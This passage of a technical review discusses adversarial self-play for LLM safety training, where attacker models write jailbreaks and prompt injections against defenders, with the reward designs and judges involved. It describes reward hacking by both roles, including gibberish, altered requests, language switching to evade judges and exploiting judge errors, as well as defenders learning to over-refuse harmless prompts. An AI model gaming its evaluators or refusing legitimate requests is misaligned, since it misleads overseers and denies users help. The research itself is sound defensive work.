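Liu and colleagues tested how well training can do this. They ran Self-RedTeam from both the ordinary and the abliterated Llama 3.1 8B, and compared it with training the defender on fixed prompts. The runs in the table also included supervised fine-tuning on example answers to harmless prompts, which helps preserve the model's ordinary conversational ability. The first three rows give the ASR, where lower is better. The last row gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered, where higher is better.

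| Test (%) | Ordinary: before | Ordinary: fixed prompts | Ordinary: self-play | Abliterated: before | Abliterated: fixed prompts | Abliterated: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 16.3 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 74.7 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Do Anything Now | 54.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 93.7 | 45.2 | 39.6 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 98.4 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

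Self-play restored most of the abliterated model's lost safety. It began by giving harmful replies to nearly every adversarial WildJailbreak prompt and finished within three points of the model that had started with its refusals intact. It remained clearly worse than that model on Do Anything Now, a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. It also came to refuse harmless prompts much more often, rejecting about one in five.

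So a willing starting model doesn't necessarily produce an unsafe defender, at least when users send it ordinary requests and jailbreaks. But these tests don't give the finished model the attacker's instructions, so they don't answer the objection by Paulus and colleagues that it might still write attacks if someone gave it those instructions.

The table doesn't establish that removing refusals makes self-play more useful, because the results differ with and without supervised fine-tuning. With it, self-play beat training on fixed prompts by 19 points on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts from the abliterated start, but by less than 5 from the ordinary one. Without it, self-play lowered ASR by more than 20 points for the ordinary model (from 34.5% to 14.0%) and by 16 for the abliterated model (from 69.5% to 53.6%). The results do suggest that the ordinary Llama wrote enough real attacks to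 help its defender, despite sometimes refusing.

### The capability gap

A willing attacker can still be too weak. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the attacker and the model it attacks, the defender. An attacker has to predict what the defender will recognise, disguise a request while keeping its meaning, and learn from failed attempts. If the defender is much more capable, it may recognise every disguise the attacker tries, leaving few successful attacks to train on.

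When the attacker and defender share weights, the capability gap between them stays at about zero. Outside attackers can be more capable than the defender. In the X-Teaming attacks that Liu and colleagues used as a test, GPT-4o planned the attacks and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model carried them out, against defenders with 3 to 14 billion parameters. This may partly explain why X-Teaming kept succeeding after training, though it also had several turns of conversation, while Self-RedTeam's attacker had one.

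General ability isn't enough, however. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so comparing the two mainly shows what further attacker training adds. Wallace and colleagues gave both models ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Both attackers had the same tools and could carry lessons from one task to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. A capable model without attacker training may therefore look strong against a defender with obvious weaknesses, and fall behind only once those are gone.

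AdvGame offers indirect evidence that the starting model still matters after training. The original Qwen and Llama models were about equally vulnerable to PAIR and TAP, which succeeded on between 43% and 49% of requests. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 56% of requests against Qwen but only 34% against Llama. If each result comes from the attacker trained in that model's own run, as the set-up implies, the attacker that started from abliterated Llama was the weaker one. Paulus and colleagues also regard Qwen as the stronger base model, so the loss from abliteration may explain only part of the gap.

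Letting the attacker reason before it writes, which might make it more capable, has had mixed results. In AdvGame, an attacker without a reasoning step led to a slightly better defender. Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning step from both roles in runs without supervised fine-tuning. The attack success rate on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts rose from 27% to 31% for the 14B Qwen model but fell from 51% to 32% for the 3B model. Because the defender changed as well, we can't tell from these figures how much reasoning helps an attacker.

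### Repeated queries and independent tries

The same attacker becomes stronger if it can try more than once. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which the attacker writes N separate attacks and succeeds if any of them works. If each has probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 5%, at least one of five tries succeeds 23% of the time. But the attacker learns nothing between tries, so if its usual approach can't work on a particular goal, p is close to zero for that goal and further tries are mostly wasted.

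An attacker that sees the defender's response to each draft can improve the next one. Suppose, as an invented example, that its chance of success starts at 5% and rises by 5 percentage points with each draft. Its chance of succeeding within five tries is then

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 56%

which is more than twice the figure for independent tries, from the same starting skill.

GPT-Red has a terminal, where it can write drafts of an attack or code that generates them, and a tool that inserts a draft into the defender's task and runs the defender. The tool can return everything the defender did, feedback from judges, and the probability that the defender gave to each piece of text it wrote. These probabilities can help even when an attack fails, because they may show that a draft made the unwanted action more likely. Only the attack that GPT-Red submits counts toward training,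 and the procedure discards the defender's responses to earlier drafts.

Wallace and colleagues compared two ways for a helpful-only attacker to make a GPT-5-series defender break its developer's instructions. The attacker, which received no training during the experiment, either made independent attempts or queried the defender repeatedly and revised its attack. For the same number of queries, revising gave a higher attack success rate, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. Training the attacker helped further. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, the trained attacker GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, and it tended to use more of them.

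Training can partly make up for a lack of feedback. AdvGame's attacker never sees the defender's response before writing its next attack, but with ten independent tries it matched or beat PAIR and TAP against Qwen. However, Paulus and colleagues didn't give the methods equal budgets, so the comparison doesn't measure efficiency. Allowing ten tries also produces a higher success rate than a single-try test would. If every request were equally hard, a 56% success rate over ten tries would mean that each attack had only about an 8% chance of working.

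Repeated queries increase the compute needed for training, because the defender has to run again for each draft. They can also give the attacker more information than a real attacker would have, particularly the text probabilities. This extra information is less of a problem for training, where the aim is to find as many failures as possible, than for estimating how often real attacks would succeed.

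### What a weak attacker costs the defender

The most direct way to measure this effect is to compare a defender trained against an improving attacker with one trained against an attacker that never improves. Paulus and colleagues made this comparison by training an attacker only for format. The table covers three collections of adversarial prompts, and its last column gives the share of the full system's ASR reduction that the run with the fixed attacker achieved.

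| Test | Original Qwen ASR | Fixed attacker ASR | Trained attacker ASR | Share of reduction achieved with fixed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 99% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% | 87% |
| Do Anything Now | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came without training the attacker. One reason may be that the fixed attacker was an ordinary Qwen model, willing to attack and as capable as the defender was at the start. It produced fresh rewrites throughout training, and the defender may have needed little more to learn the basic habit of steering away from harmful requests. Training the attacker looks more important when measured by the remaining failures. On WildJailbreak, the defender trained against the fixed attacker failed about twice as often as the one trained against the learning attacker. However, all three collections consist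 of attacks written in advance, so they may miss weaknesses that only an adaptive attacker would find.

The advantage of self-play over fixed prompts in Liu and colleagues' results also depends on the test. With supervised fine-tuning included, the 14B Qwen model's ASR on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts was 50.5% after training on fixed prompts and 37.2% after self-play. On Do Anything Now, the rates were almost identical, at 10.4% and 10.6%. For the 3B and 7B models, self-play was also clearly better on WildJailbreak and no better on Do Anything Now. Self-RedTeam's attacker is trained on requests from WildJailbreak, so its defender may learn to handle rewrites of that kind more than persona jailbreaks. Here too, self-play's extra training examples may explain part of the gap on WildJailbreak.

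For prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three attackers: a prompted model that didn't learn, a similar model that could query the defender, and an attacker trained through self-play. The defender facing the trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust in held-out tests. This is stronger evidence for training the attacker than the HarmBench result from AdvGame, but it covers only direct prompt injection, where the attack is in a chat message.

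Training on weak attacks can still help a defender resist strong ones. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, it ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these and other held-out tests, and 89% in the best case. But even the weaker half came from an exceptionally strong attacker, so the result is little evidence that a defender can learn as much from an attacker whose best attacks are weak.

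A weak attacker can also make the defender refuse too much. The attacker must both disguise harmful requests and make harmless ones look suspicious, and it may be much better at the first. The defender will then rarely see a harmless prompt that looks suspicious, and it may learn to refuse all suspicious-looking prompts. Paulus and colleagues think this happened in their Llama run, where the defender went from answering 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts to answering 69.9%. With the stronger Qwen attacker, the share fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

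On XSTest, where harmless questions contain words such as "kill", the Llama defender's rate of helpful answers rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so it had not simply become more cautious about alarming words. The problem was confined to harmless prompts built like jailbreaks, which fits the explanation that the attacker produced too few of them. Paulus and colleagues note that adding a varied set of such prompts to the training data is a known remedy, but they left it out to study how the attacker and defender affect each other.

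## Designing rewards that cannot be won cheaply

Training makes a model better at whatever earns reward, which isn't always what its builders wanted. An attacker might score well by confusing the defender, swapping the seed for a different request or breaking the rules of the exercise. A defender might score well by refusing everything. Such wins raise the score without exposing or fixing a real weakness. An attacker can also win so rarely that it has nothing to learn from.

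### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Self-RedTeam's safety guarantee (Theorem 1 in Liu and colleagues) is that the defender replies safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium. The proof compares this defender with one that refuses everything. If the equilibrium defender answered even one prompt unsafely, an attacker could hold the defender's average score at −1 by repeating that prompt. The defender could get 0 by always refusing, so the pair would not be at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful.

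The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt can get a safe reply once and an unsafe one the next time. The argument then shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least what a refusal would earn. Suppose safe replies to a prompt score 0.5. The defender could answer it unsafely a third of the time and still average 0, and an attacker that already keeps the defender's average score at 0 would gain nothing by sending it.

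### The defender that always refuses

La Malfa and colleagues object that a useless defender can also satisfy the theorem. If an attacker sends only malicious requests, for which no safe reply scores above 0, the defender can't do better than refuse. If the defender refuses everything, every prompt scores 0, so the attacker can't do better either. The pair is a Nash equilibrium and the defender is safe, but it also refuses harmless requests, such as a request for a recipe.

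La Malfa and colleagues compare the defender at the other extreme to an oracle. It refuses malicious requests and gives the most helpful safe reply to everything else. At equilibrium, its attacker also sends only malicious requests, because a harmless one would give the defender a positive score. The average score is therefore zero with either defender. The two defenders differ only on harmless requests, which the attacker never sends, so training on this score does not favor the useful one.

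This objection holds only if the attacker has stopped sending harmless prompts. In Self-RedTeam, half the seed prompts are harmless, and the attacker earns a reward for keeping them harmless. The implemented rewards also treat refusals differently from those in the theorem. Liu and colleagues write the reward sizes as symbols without giving values. The table sets each to 1 and omits the reward for correct formatting.

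| Prompt | Defender's reply | Reward for harmlessness | Reward for refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful reply | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful reply | −1 | +1 | 0 |

On an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that always refuses earns an average reward of 1, and a perfect defender earns 2. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium as long as the defender still receives harmless prompts. It wouldn't be one even if the attacker could choose its prompts freely. The attacker loses 2 on each harmful prompt that is refused and nothing on each harmless one, so it would switch to harmless prompts, and the defender would then gain by answering them. The objection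 by La Malfa and colleagues therefore applies more to the abstract game than to the training that Liu and colleagues carried out.

Liu and colleagues connect the two games by treating the extra rewards as limits on what each side may do, such as a rule that the defender may not refuse harmless prompts. Since nobody can strictly impose such limits on a neural network, Liu and colleagues use penalties instead, and argue that large enough penalties bring the result close to the equilibrium of the restricted game. A strict limit would rule out the always-refusing defender that the proof relies on, so the proof needs a substitute, such as a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers the rest harmlessly.

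Even with the implemented rewards, a defender that can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones has an incentive to refuse too often. If a prompt has probability h of being harmful, the expected reward is 2h for refusing and 2 − 4h for answering in full, so refusing is better once h exceeds one-third. Doubling the reward for correct refusals would raise this threshold to 40%, but no increase could raise it to 50%, because a harmful reply is penalized under both rewards.

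Liu and colleagues saw this kind of over-refusal when they trained Llama without hidden reasoning. The share of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that it answered fell from 98.4% to 52.8%, though it still answered 98.5% of the plainer harmless questions in XSTest. With hidden reasoning and the same rewards, it answered 85.2% of the suspicious-looking prompts. The rewards favored a defender that could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones over one that refused too much, but Llama seems to have needed hidden reasoning to learn the difference.

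### Gibberish and unhelpful answers

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains from anything that lowers the defender's reward, including failures that have nothing to do with safety. Paulus and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes the defender write gibberish. Gibberish is neither a good refusal of a harmful request nor a useful answer to a harmless one, so the defender loses. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender fragile.

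AdvGame gives the attacker its own goal instead of the negative of the defender's reward. On a harmful seed, the defender should deflect the request by offering safe, related information, while the attacker tries to make the defender comply. On a harmless seed, the goals are swapped, so the defender should comply and the attacker tries to make it deflect. Gibberish achieves none of these goals, so neither side gains from it. This makes AdvGame a general-sum game, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

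The rewards in GPT-Red work similarly for prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues check separately whether the attacker achieved its goal, such as stealing data, and whether the defender finished its task. If the attack only confuses the defender into abandoning its task, neither earns a reward. Under zero-sum rewards, the attacker would have earned something for the disruption.

Theorem 1 doesn't cover general-sum games. Paulus and colleagues instead show that their game has a single equilibrium, because a penalty keeps each model close to its starting point. At equilibrium, the defender's probability for each reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(R/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where R is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, the value they used, a one-unit difference in reward between two replies makes the worse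 reply about 22,000 times less likely, relative to the better one, than it was in the starting model. Unsafe replies become rare but never impossible. In the argument, the defender's policy can also depend on the original seed, which a real defender never sees.

AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in other ways, including its separate weights, so it is unknown how much the swapped goals improve the defender. Gibberish is less of a problem with Self-RedTeam's three labels. A gibberish reply to a harmful prompt would presumably count as harmless but not as a refusal, so the attacker would score 0 instead of losing 2.

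A defender that answered a harmless prompt with gibberish would earn the full reward of 2, because none of the labels measures usefulness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training on the game rewards alone can damage conversation quality. The 14B Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares its answers with those of a stronger model, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary answers brought it back to 38.1%. But the rewards can't fully explain the drop, because the version without hidden reasoning kept a win rate of 37.7% without this fine-tuning.

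### Attacks that change the request

An attacker can also win by replacing its seed with a request that is easier to exploit. Self-RedTeam discourages this with a bonus for faithful rewrites and an equal penalty for unfaithful ones. With every reward set to 1, the penalty is sometimes too small. For example, if the seed is harmless and the defender answers everything, an attacker that keeps the seed harmless loses 2 in the game and gains 1 for faithfulness, for a total of −1. An attacker that turns the seed into a harmful request gains 2 and loses 1, for a total of +1. The faithfulness bonus and penalty would each have to exceed 2 for the faithful rewrite to score higher in this case.

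This may explain part of what happened when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attack success rate stayed high, but faithfulness fell to about 60%. Half the seeds were harmless, so faithfulness would fall to that level if the attacker kept every harmful seed harmful and turned four in five of the harmless ones into harmful requests. Liu and colleagues don't give this breakdown, so the real pattern may differ. In self-play, the defender soon learns to refuse plainly harmful requests, so this substitution earns the attacker less reward.

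Self-RedTeam also defines faithfulness loosely. The judge checks only whether the rewrite falls in the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless. An attacker could turn a request about burglary into one about propaganda and still get the bonus. Similarly, the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender kept writing about disinformation campaigns for many unrelated seeds.

The same check can penalise the attacker for its best-disguised requests. Suppose the attacker hides a harmful request so well that both the defender and the judge take it for harmless, and the defender provides the harmful material. If each reward term is +1 or −1, the attacker gets +1 for the harmful reply, −1 because the defender seems to have been right not to refuse, and −1 because the prompt appears unfaithful. Its total is −1, the same as it would get if the defender had recognised the request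 and refused. The attacker therefore learns to write prompts that fool the defender but not the judge, and the defender gets little practice on prompts that fool both.

AdvGame makes faithfulness a condition of winning instead of a bonus, so an unfaithful attack can never beat a faithful one, however much harm it elicits. The judge compares the rewrite with the seed's meaning and is told beforehand whether the seed was harmful, which should help with disguised requests. The drawback is that the judge's mistakes matter more, because a good attack loses if the judge wrongly calls it unfaithful.

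AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in June 2026, deals with the problem mainly by scoring the defender's reply against the original harmful request. If the attacker changes the subject, even a harmful reply earns little reward. The attacker rewrites only harmful seeds, so it has no harmless ones to corrupt. The defender's harmless prompts are ordinary ones, so the attacker gives it no practice with harmless prompts that look like attacks.

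### Attacks that break the rules

Prompt injection allows another kind of cheating, because the attacker works inside a simulated task. A real attacker might control the text of a web page but not the search tool that retrieves it. If the attacker in training could alter the tool, it would win easily, and the defender would learn nothing useful about real web pages.

Wallace and colleagues check each GPT-Red attack with a mix of programs and language models. For example, an attack may have to match a tool's normal output format or stay below a certain length. An attack that fails the checks earns zero even if it would have worked. If failed attacks also earn zero, the attacker gains nothing by cheating rather than failing, but it isn't penalized more for cheating either. Wallace and colleagues report that the checks are highly effective, based on a qualitative assessment.

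Bullwinkel and colleagues found simpler exploits by both the attacker and the defender. In conversations of several turns, the attacker often started answering the harmful request instead of trying to get the defender to answer it. They therefore give the attacker's prompt a score of zero if it contains features typical of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists. To prevent the defender from evading the judge by switching languages, they give it no reward if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in its reply are non-Latin.

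### Errors by the judge

These rules work only as well as the judge that applies them. A judge usually makes some errors consistently, and training rewards whichever side learns to exploit them. Paulus and colleagues try to reduce such errors by having the judge compare two candidates instead of scoring each alone. They cite earlier work in which language models chose the better of two answers more reliably than they scored answers.

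Their method assumes that each reply has an underlying reward R and that the judge prefers reply y to reply y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R(y) − R(y′)))

If the rewards are equal, each reply wins half the time. If y's reward is one unit higher, y wins 73% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so a judge that scored every reply on some topic too high by the same amount would still give the right preferences.

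Cancelling out uniform generosity can't be why pairwise judging helped in AdvGame, however. When Paulus and colleagues tested individual scoring, they still turned each pair of scores into a preference, which would have cancelled it out too. More likely, a judge that sees both replies can detect small differences, whereas separate scores may be tied or noisy.

Individual scoring raised the attack success rate on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts from 8.5% to 30.8%, and on Do Anything Now from 10.3% to 20.7%. The quality of open-ended answers on ArenaHard also fell, from 61.3 to 56.3. Yet the run with individual scores seemed to be doing better during training, because both models earned higher rewards on the validation prompts. Those rewards came from the weaker form of judging, which Paulus and colleagues suggest the models had learned to exploit. They don't claim that pairwise judging is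 always better.

AdvGame also makes it harder for the attacker to win by luck. The defender answers each attack twice, and the judge compares two attacks using the defender's better reply to each. If an attack has a 50% chance of drawing an unsafe reply, both replies will be unsafe only 25% of the time, so reliable attacks have an advantage.

Liu and colleagues tested whether Self-RedTeam's gains came from exploiting its judge, WildGuard. They retrained the 7B Qwen model with a newer judge, Qwen3Guard, and evaluated it with WildGuard. If the gains had come from WildGuard's errors, the retrained defender should have scored worse than the original. Instead it scored better on eight of eleven safety measures, and the attack success rate on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts fell from 48.9% to 44.1%. The test can't detect errors that both judges share.

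### When the attacker never wins

A strict and accurate judge may leave a weak attacker with almost no rewards. In GRPO, the learning algorithm in AdvGRPO and one version of AdvGame, the model makes several attempts at the same request, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The advantage of an attempt, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

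(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the rewards don't show which attempts were better. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantages in such groups to zero, so these attempts contribute nothing to the update.

Suppose each attack has a 2% chance of success and earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. In a group of eight independent attacks, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so the attacker learns from only about 15% of its groups. If the success rate rises to 10%, the share of groups with no success falls to 43%. Larger groups also help, but groups of 64 require eight times as much generated text, and with a 2% success rate, 27% of them would still contain no success.

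A weak attacker also gives the defender little to learn from. When nearly every attack fails, nearly every reply earns the defender full reward, so the rewards barely distinguish one reply from another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when both models start from scratch, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones.

Pairwise judging partly avoids this problem, because the judge picks a winner even if both attacks fail. If the defender refuses one request outright and gives a vague partial answer to the other, the attacker can learn from the difference. But if both replies are the same stock refusal, the judge's choice is nearly random.

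### Graded rewards and a head start in AdvGRPO

AdvGRPO uses GPT-4.1 as a judge that gives several scores between 0 and 1 instead of a single yes-or-no result. The attack score measures how far the defender's reply fulfils the harmful request. The prompt score measures whether the attacker's prompt is coherent, stays faithful to the request and follows the strategy in its instructions. This lets the attacker learn from a group in which every attack failed, because some prompts were still better than others. However, a well-written prompt can score well even when the attack fails, so the prompt score alone could reward an attacker for looking convincing.

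Attackers that reason before writing receive a third score, which rewards short, committed reasoning and is zero if the model backs out of the task. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that safety-trained models often recognise the task as adversarial and censor themselves, or think for so long that they lose focus. Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, started with an ASR of 0% against GPT-4.1 on requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Its reasoning score stayed near zero for about ten steps before rising, and the ASR eventually reached 79%. A model that never succeeds could not have learned from a yes-or-no reward for success. But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report a run with such a reward, so it is uncertain how much the graded scores contributed.

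When the scores are added together, the one that varies most can outweigh the others. AdvGRPO therefore uses GDPO, which normalises each score within its group before combining them. The invented figures below show the difference for four attacks on one request, with both scores weighted equally.

| Attack | Attack score | Prompt score | Advantage if added first | Combined value if normalised first |
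|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | +1.27 | +0.84 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.35 | +1.73 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | −1.50 | −1.99 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | −0.12 | −0.58 |

Only attack B made any progress against the defender. If training adds the scores first, it encourages attack A most, because A was well written. If it normalises the scores before adding them, it encourages B most. GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch, a step the table leaves out. But normalising also magnifies noise, so if the judge had given B its 0.1 by mistake, training would have encouraged B just as strongly.

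AdvGRPO also trains the attacker alone before the two models take turns training for ten steps each. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the parts of this method one at a time and trained each version from three random starting points. The table shows the average ASR in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Test | Full recipe | Scores added first | One step per turn | No head start |
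|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 7.1 ± 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
| Do Anything Now | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

Without the head start, the average is worse on every test, which fits the idea that a defender learns little from a weak attacker. But the evidence is thin, with only three runs per version. On WildJailbreak, the 10-point difference is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily account for it. Results on WildJailbreak also depended far more on the random starting point without the head start or the separate normalisation. That may matter more than the difference in averages to a builder who can do only one run.

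A larger attacker also helped. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen defender against attackers of two sizes. The ASR on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts fell from 85.9% to 31.7% with the 7B attacker and to 21.2% with the 14B one. But the defender trained against the 14B attacker answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking harmless prompts, compared with 95.6% for the one trained against the 7B attacker and 99.2% for the original model. A plausible cause is that the attacker disguises only harmful requests.

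Bullwinkel and colleagues compare these results with those of Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, but they took the latter figures from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge. The same original Qwen model has a HarmBench attack success rate of 18.8% in one paper and 31.6% in the other, so small differences between the methods mean little.

### A judge that learns with the players

In all these systems the judge stays fixed while the attacker and defender learn, so they have time to discover its errors. TriPlay-RL, a 2026 system by Tan and colleagues, trains a third role, an evaluator, alongside the attacker and defender. According to La Malfa and colleagues, the evaluator is meant to stabilise the training.

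Retraining the judge during self-play could correct its errors as the players begin to exploit them. Suppose a fixed judge fails to flag harmful instructions written as dialogue in a play. Few replies take that form at first, so the error has little effect. But the defender is rewarded for safety each time it gives such a reply, so training makes these replies more common. The measured attack success rate falls while the defender continues to give harmful help. Retraining the judge on a correctly labelled sample of these replies would remove the defender's advantage.

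The judge's independence depends on where its labels come from. Labels from people, or from a program that checks whether an attack worked, don't shift in the players' favor. If the judge learns from its own earlier verdicts, training will reinforce its mistakes. Rewarding the judge for agreeing with the players or for keeping their scores stable is riskier still, because it could then earn reward by labeling difficult cases safe. If all three roles share weights, an update to the defender could also change the judge's verdicts on the defender's replies.

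A fixed judge isn't fully independent either. In AdvGame's Qwen experiments, a 32B Qwen model judged two 7B models from the same family, which may share some of its blind spots. But a fixed judge applies the same standard throughout the run. With a learning judge, ASR could also fall because the judge has become more lenient, rather than because the defender has improved or the attacker has got worse. A builder can test for this by scoring the same replies with both the current judge and a saved copy of the original. If the scores differ, someone has to read the replies, because the newer judge may have drifted or may have learned to detect a trick that the original still misses.

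## Measuring whether the attacks repeat themselves

A judge can determine whether an attack worked, but not whether the attacker keeps sending nearly the same one. To measure repetition, the builder has to decide what makes two attacks alike. Researchers have separate measures for shared words, meaning and tactics, and some also measure how unusual the attacks are. These measures often give conflicting results, and an attacker that uses only one tactic can still score well on several of them.

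### Shared words

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the attacks have in common. It builds on BLEU, which researchers designed to compare machine translations with human ones. BLEU takes every run of n words in a text (an n-gram) and calculates what share of them also appears in a set of reference texts. It does this for several values of n, combines the shares with a geometric mean, and marks down texts that are shorter than the references. Self-BLEU compares each attack with all the others and averages the results. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives the formula, for N texts, as

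Self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(text i, all the other texts)

A high score means the attacks reuse the same phrases. For example, "write a story about a farmer" shares five of its six words and four of its five word pairs with "write a story about a baker", so BLEU for single words and pairs is √(5/6 × 4/5), or 0.82. "Compose tales featuring farmers" asks for much the same thing but scores 0 against both sentences because it shares no words with either.

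An attacker can lower its Self-BLEU score just by swapping in synonyms. Writing nonsense also lowers the score, since random words rarely form the same phrase twice. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues that a reliable measure shouldn't reward shuffled word order or nonsense words, because people don't regard these as variety.

Studies also calculate Self-BLEU differently. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) counts only single words, while *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) averages over sequences of one to five words. A larger set of attacks gives each one more chances to match another, so scores are comparable only when studies use the same sequence lengths and the same number of attacks.

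Text length can distort word-based measures too. Distinct-n, a simpler measure, divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. Long texts inevitably reuse common words, so they score lower. *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes a correction that divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws:

V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^G)

where V is the number of possible n-grams and G is the number in the text. With 1,000 possible words, random draws would produce about 95 different words in a text of 100 words, and about 632 in a text of 1,000. Distinct-1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.63 although both texts are equally random, while the corrected score would be 1 for both. The correction does little for longer sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so random draws would almost never repeat one, and the corrected score is nearly the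 same as the original.

### Shared meaning

Sentence embeddings can recognise a paraphrase. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

a·b / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual measure of diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of attacks.

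Embeddings reflect an attack's topic, style and length as well as its tactic. Two attacks that use the same kind of story for different crimes may have very different embeddings, while two attacks about the same crime may have similar ones even if one tells a story and the other claims authority. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that varied embeddings do not necessarily mean varied attack styles or kinds of harm.

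Tava measured how the length of attacks affects the distance between them. Even before training, the average distance between attacks on the same request was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. Attacks then grew during training, to about twice their original length in two of the three runs, which would have made them look more alike even if the attacker's tactics hadn't changed. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final estimates of retained variety from 61–63% to 68–72%, so length seems to explain about a fifth of the apparent loss of variety. It may explain more, because in two runs nearly all the later attacks fell into the longest band, which had no upper limit.

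### Counting tactics

A more direct approach is to label each attack with a tactic from a fixed list and see how evenly the attacks are spread. If p is the share of attacks that use a given tactic, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

and 2^H is the effective number of tactics. An attacker that divides its attacks equally among four tactics has an effective number of 4. If it heavily favors one of them, the number falls toward 1. The inverse Simpson index, 1/Σp², also equals 4 for an equal split but gives less weight to rare tactics. Its denominator is the chance that two attacks picked at random use the same tactic.

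Suppose 86.3% of attacks use one tactic and the remaining 13.7% are spread evenly over five others, at 2.74% each. The entropy is

0.863 × 0.213 + 5 × 0.0274 × 5.19 = 0.89 bits

so the effective number is 2^0.89, or about 1.9. The sum of squares is 0.745 + 0.004 = 0.749, so the inverse Simpson index is about 1.3. The attacker uses six tactics, but its effective number is 1.9 or 1.3 depending on the formula.

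Liu and colleagues applied the entropy formula to attacks from Self-RedTeam. They took about 250 attacks from late in each run and had GPT-4o compare each rewritten prompt with its seed and choose the main tactic from a published list of 35. The attacker trained against a fixed defender put 86.3% of its attacks into one tactic, giving an entropy of 0.90 bits and an effective number of 1.9 tactics. For the self-play attacker, the figures were 2.20 bits and 4.6 tactics. The inverse Simpson index, calculated from the published shares, gives effective numbers of about 1.3 and 4.2, so the gap does not depend on the choice of formula.

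No tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks, but the top three together made up 82%. The most common, at 29.8%, was downplaying the request with more nuanced expressions, and another 24.4% only implied the harm. If the list of tactics had combined these two, the effective number of tactics would have fallen from 4.6 to about 3.2. The labels also don't show whether an attacker that downplays a request has disguised the harm or reduced it, and reducing it would make the attack defender-friendly.

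The gap was smaller for harmless seeds, where the entropy was 2.29 bits for self-play and 1.71 for the attacker with a fixed defender (effective numbers of 4.9 and 3.3). The attacker with a fixed defender must have collapsed more on harmful seeds, because the entropy of two combined groups can't be lower than the weighted average of their separate entropies. If half the sampled seeds were harmless, its entropy on the harmful half was at most about 0.1 bits, which means that around 99% of those attacks used the same tactic.

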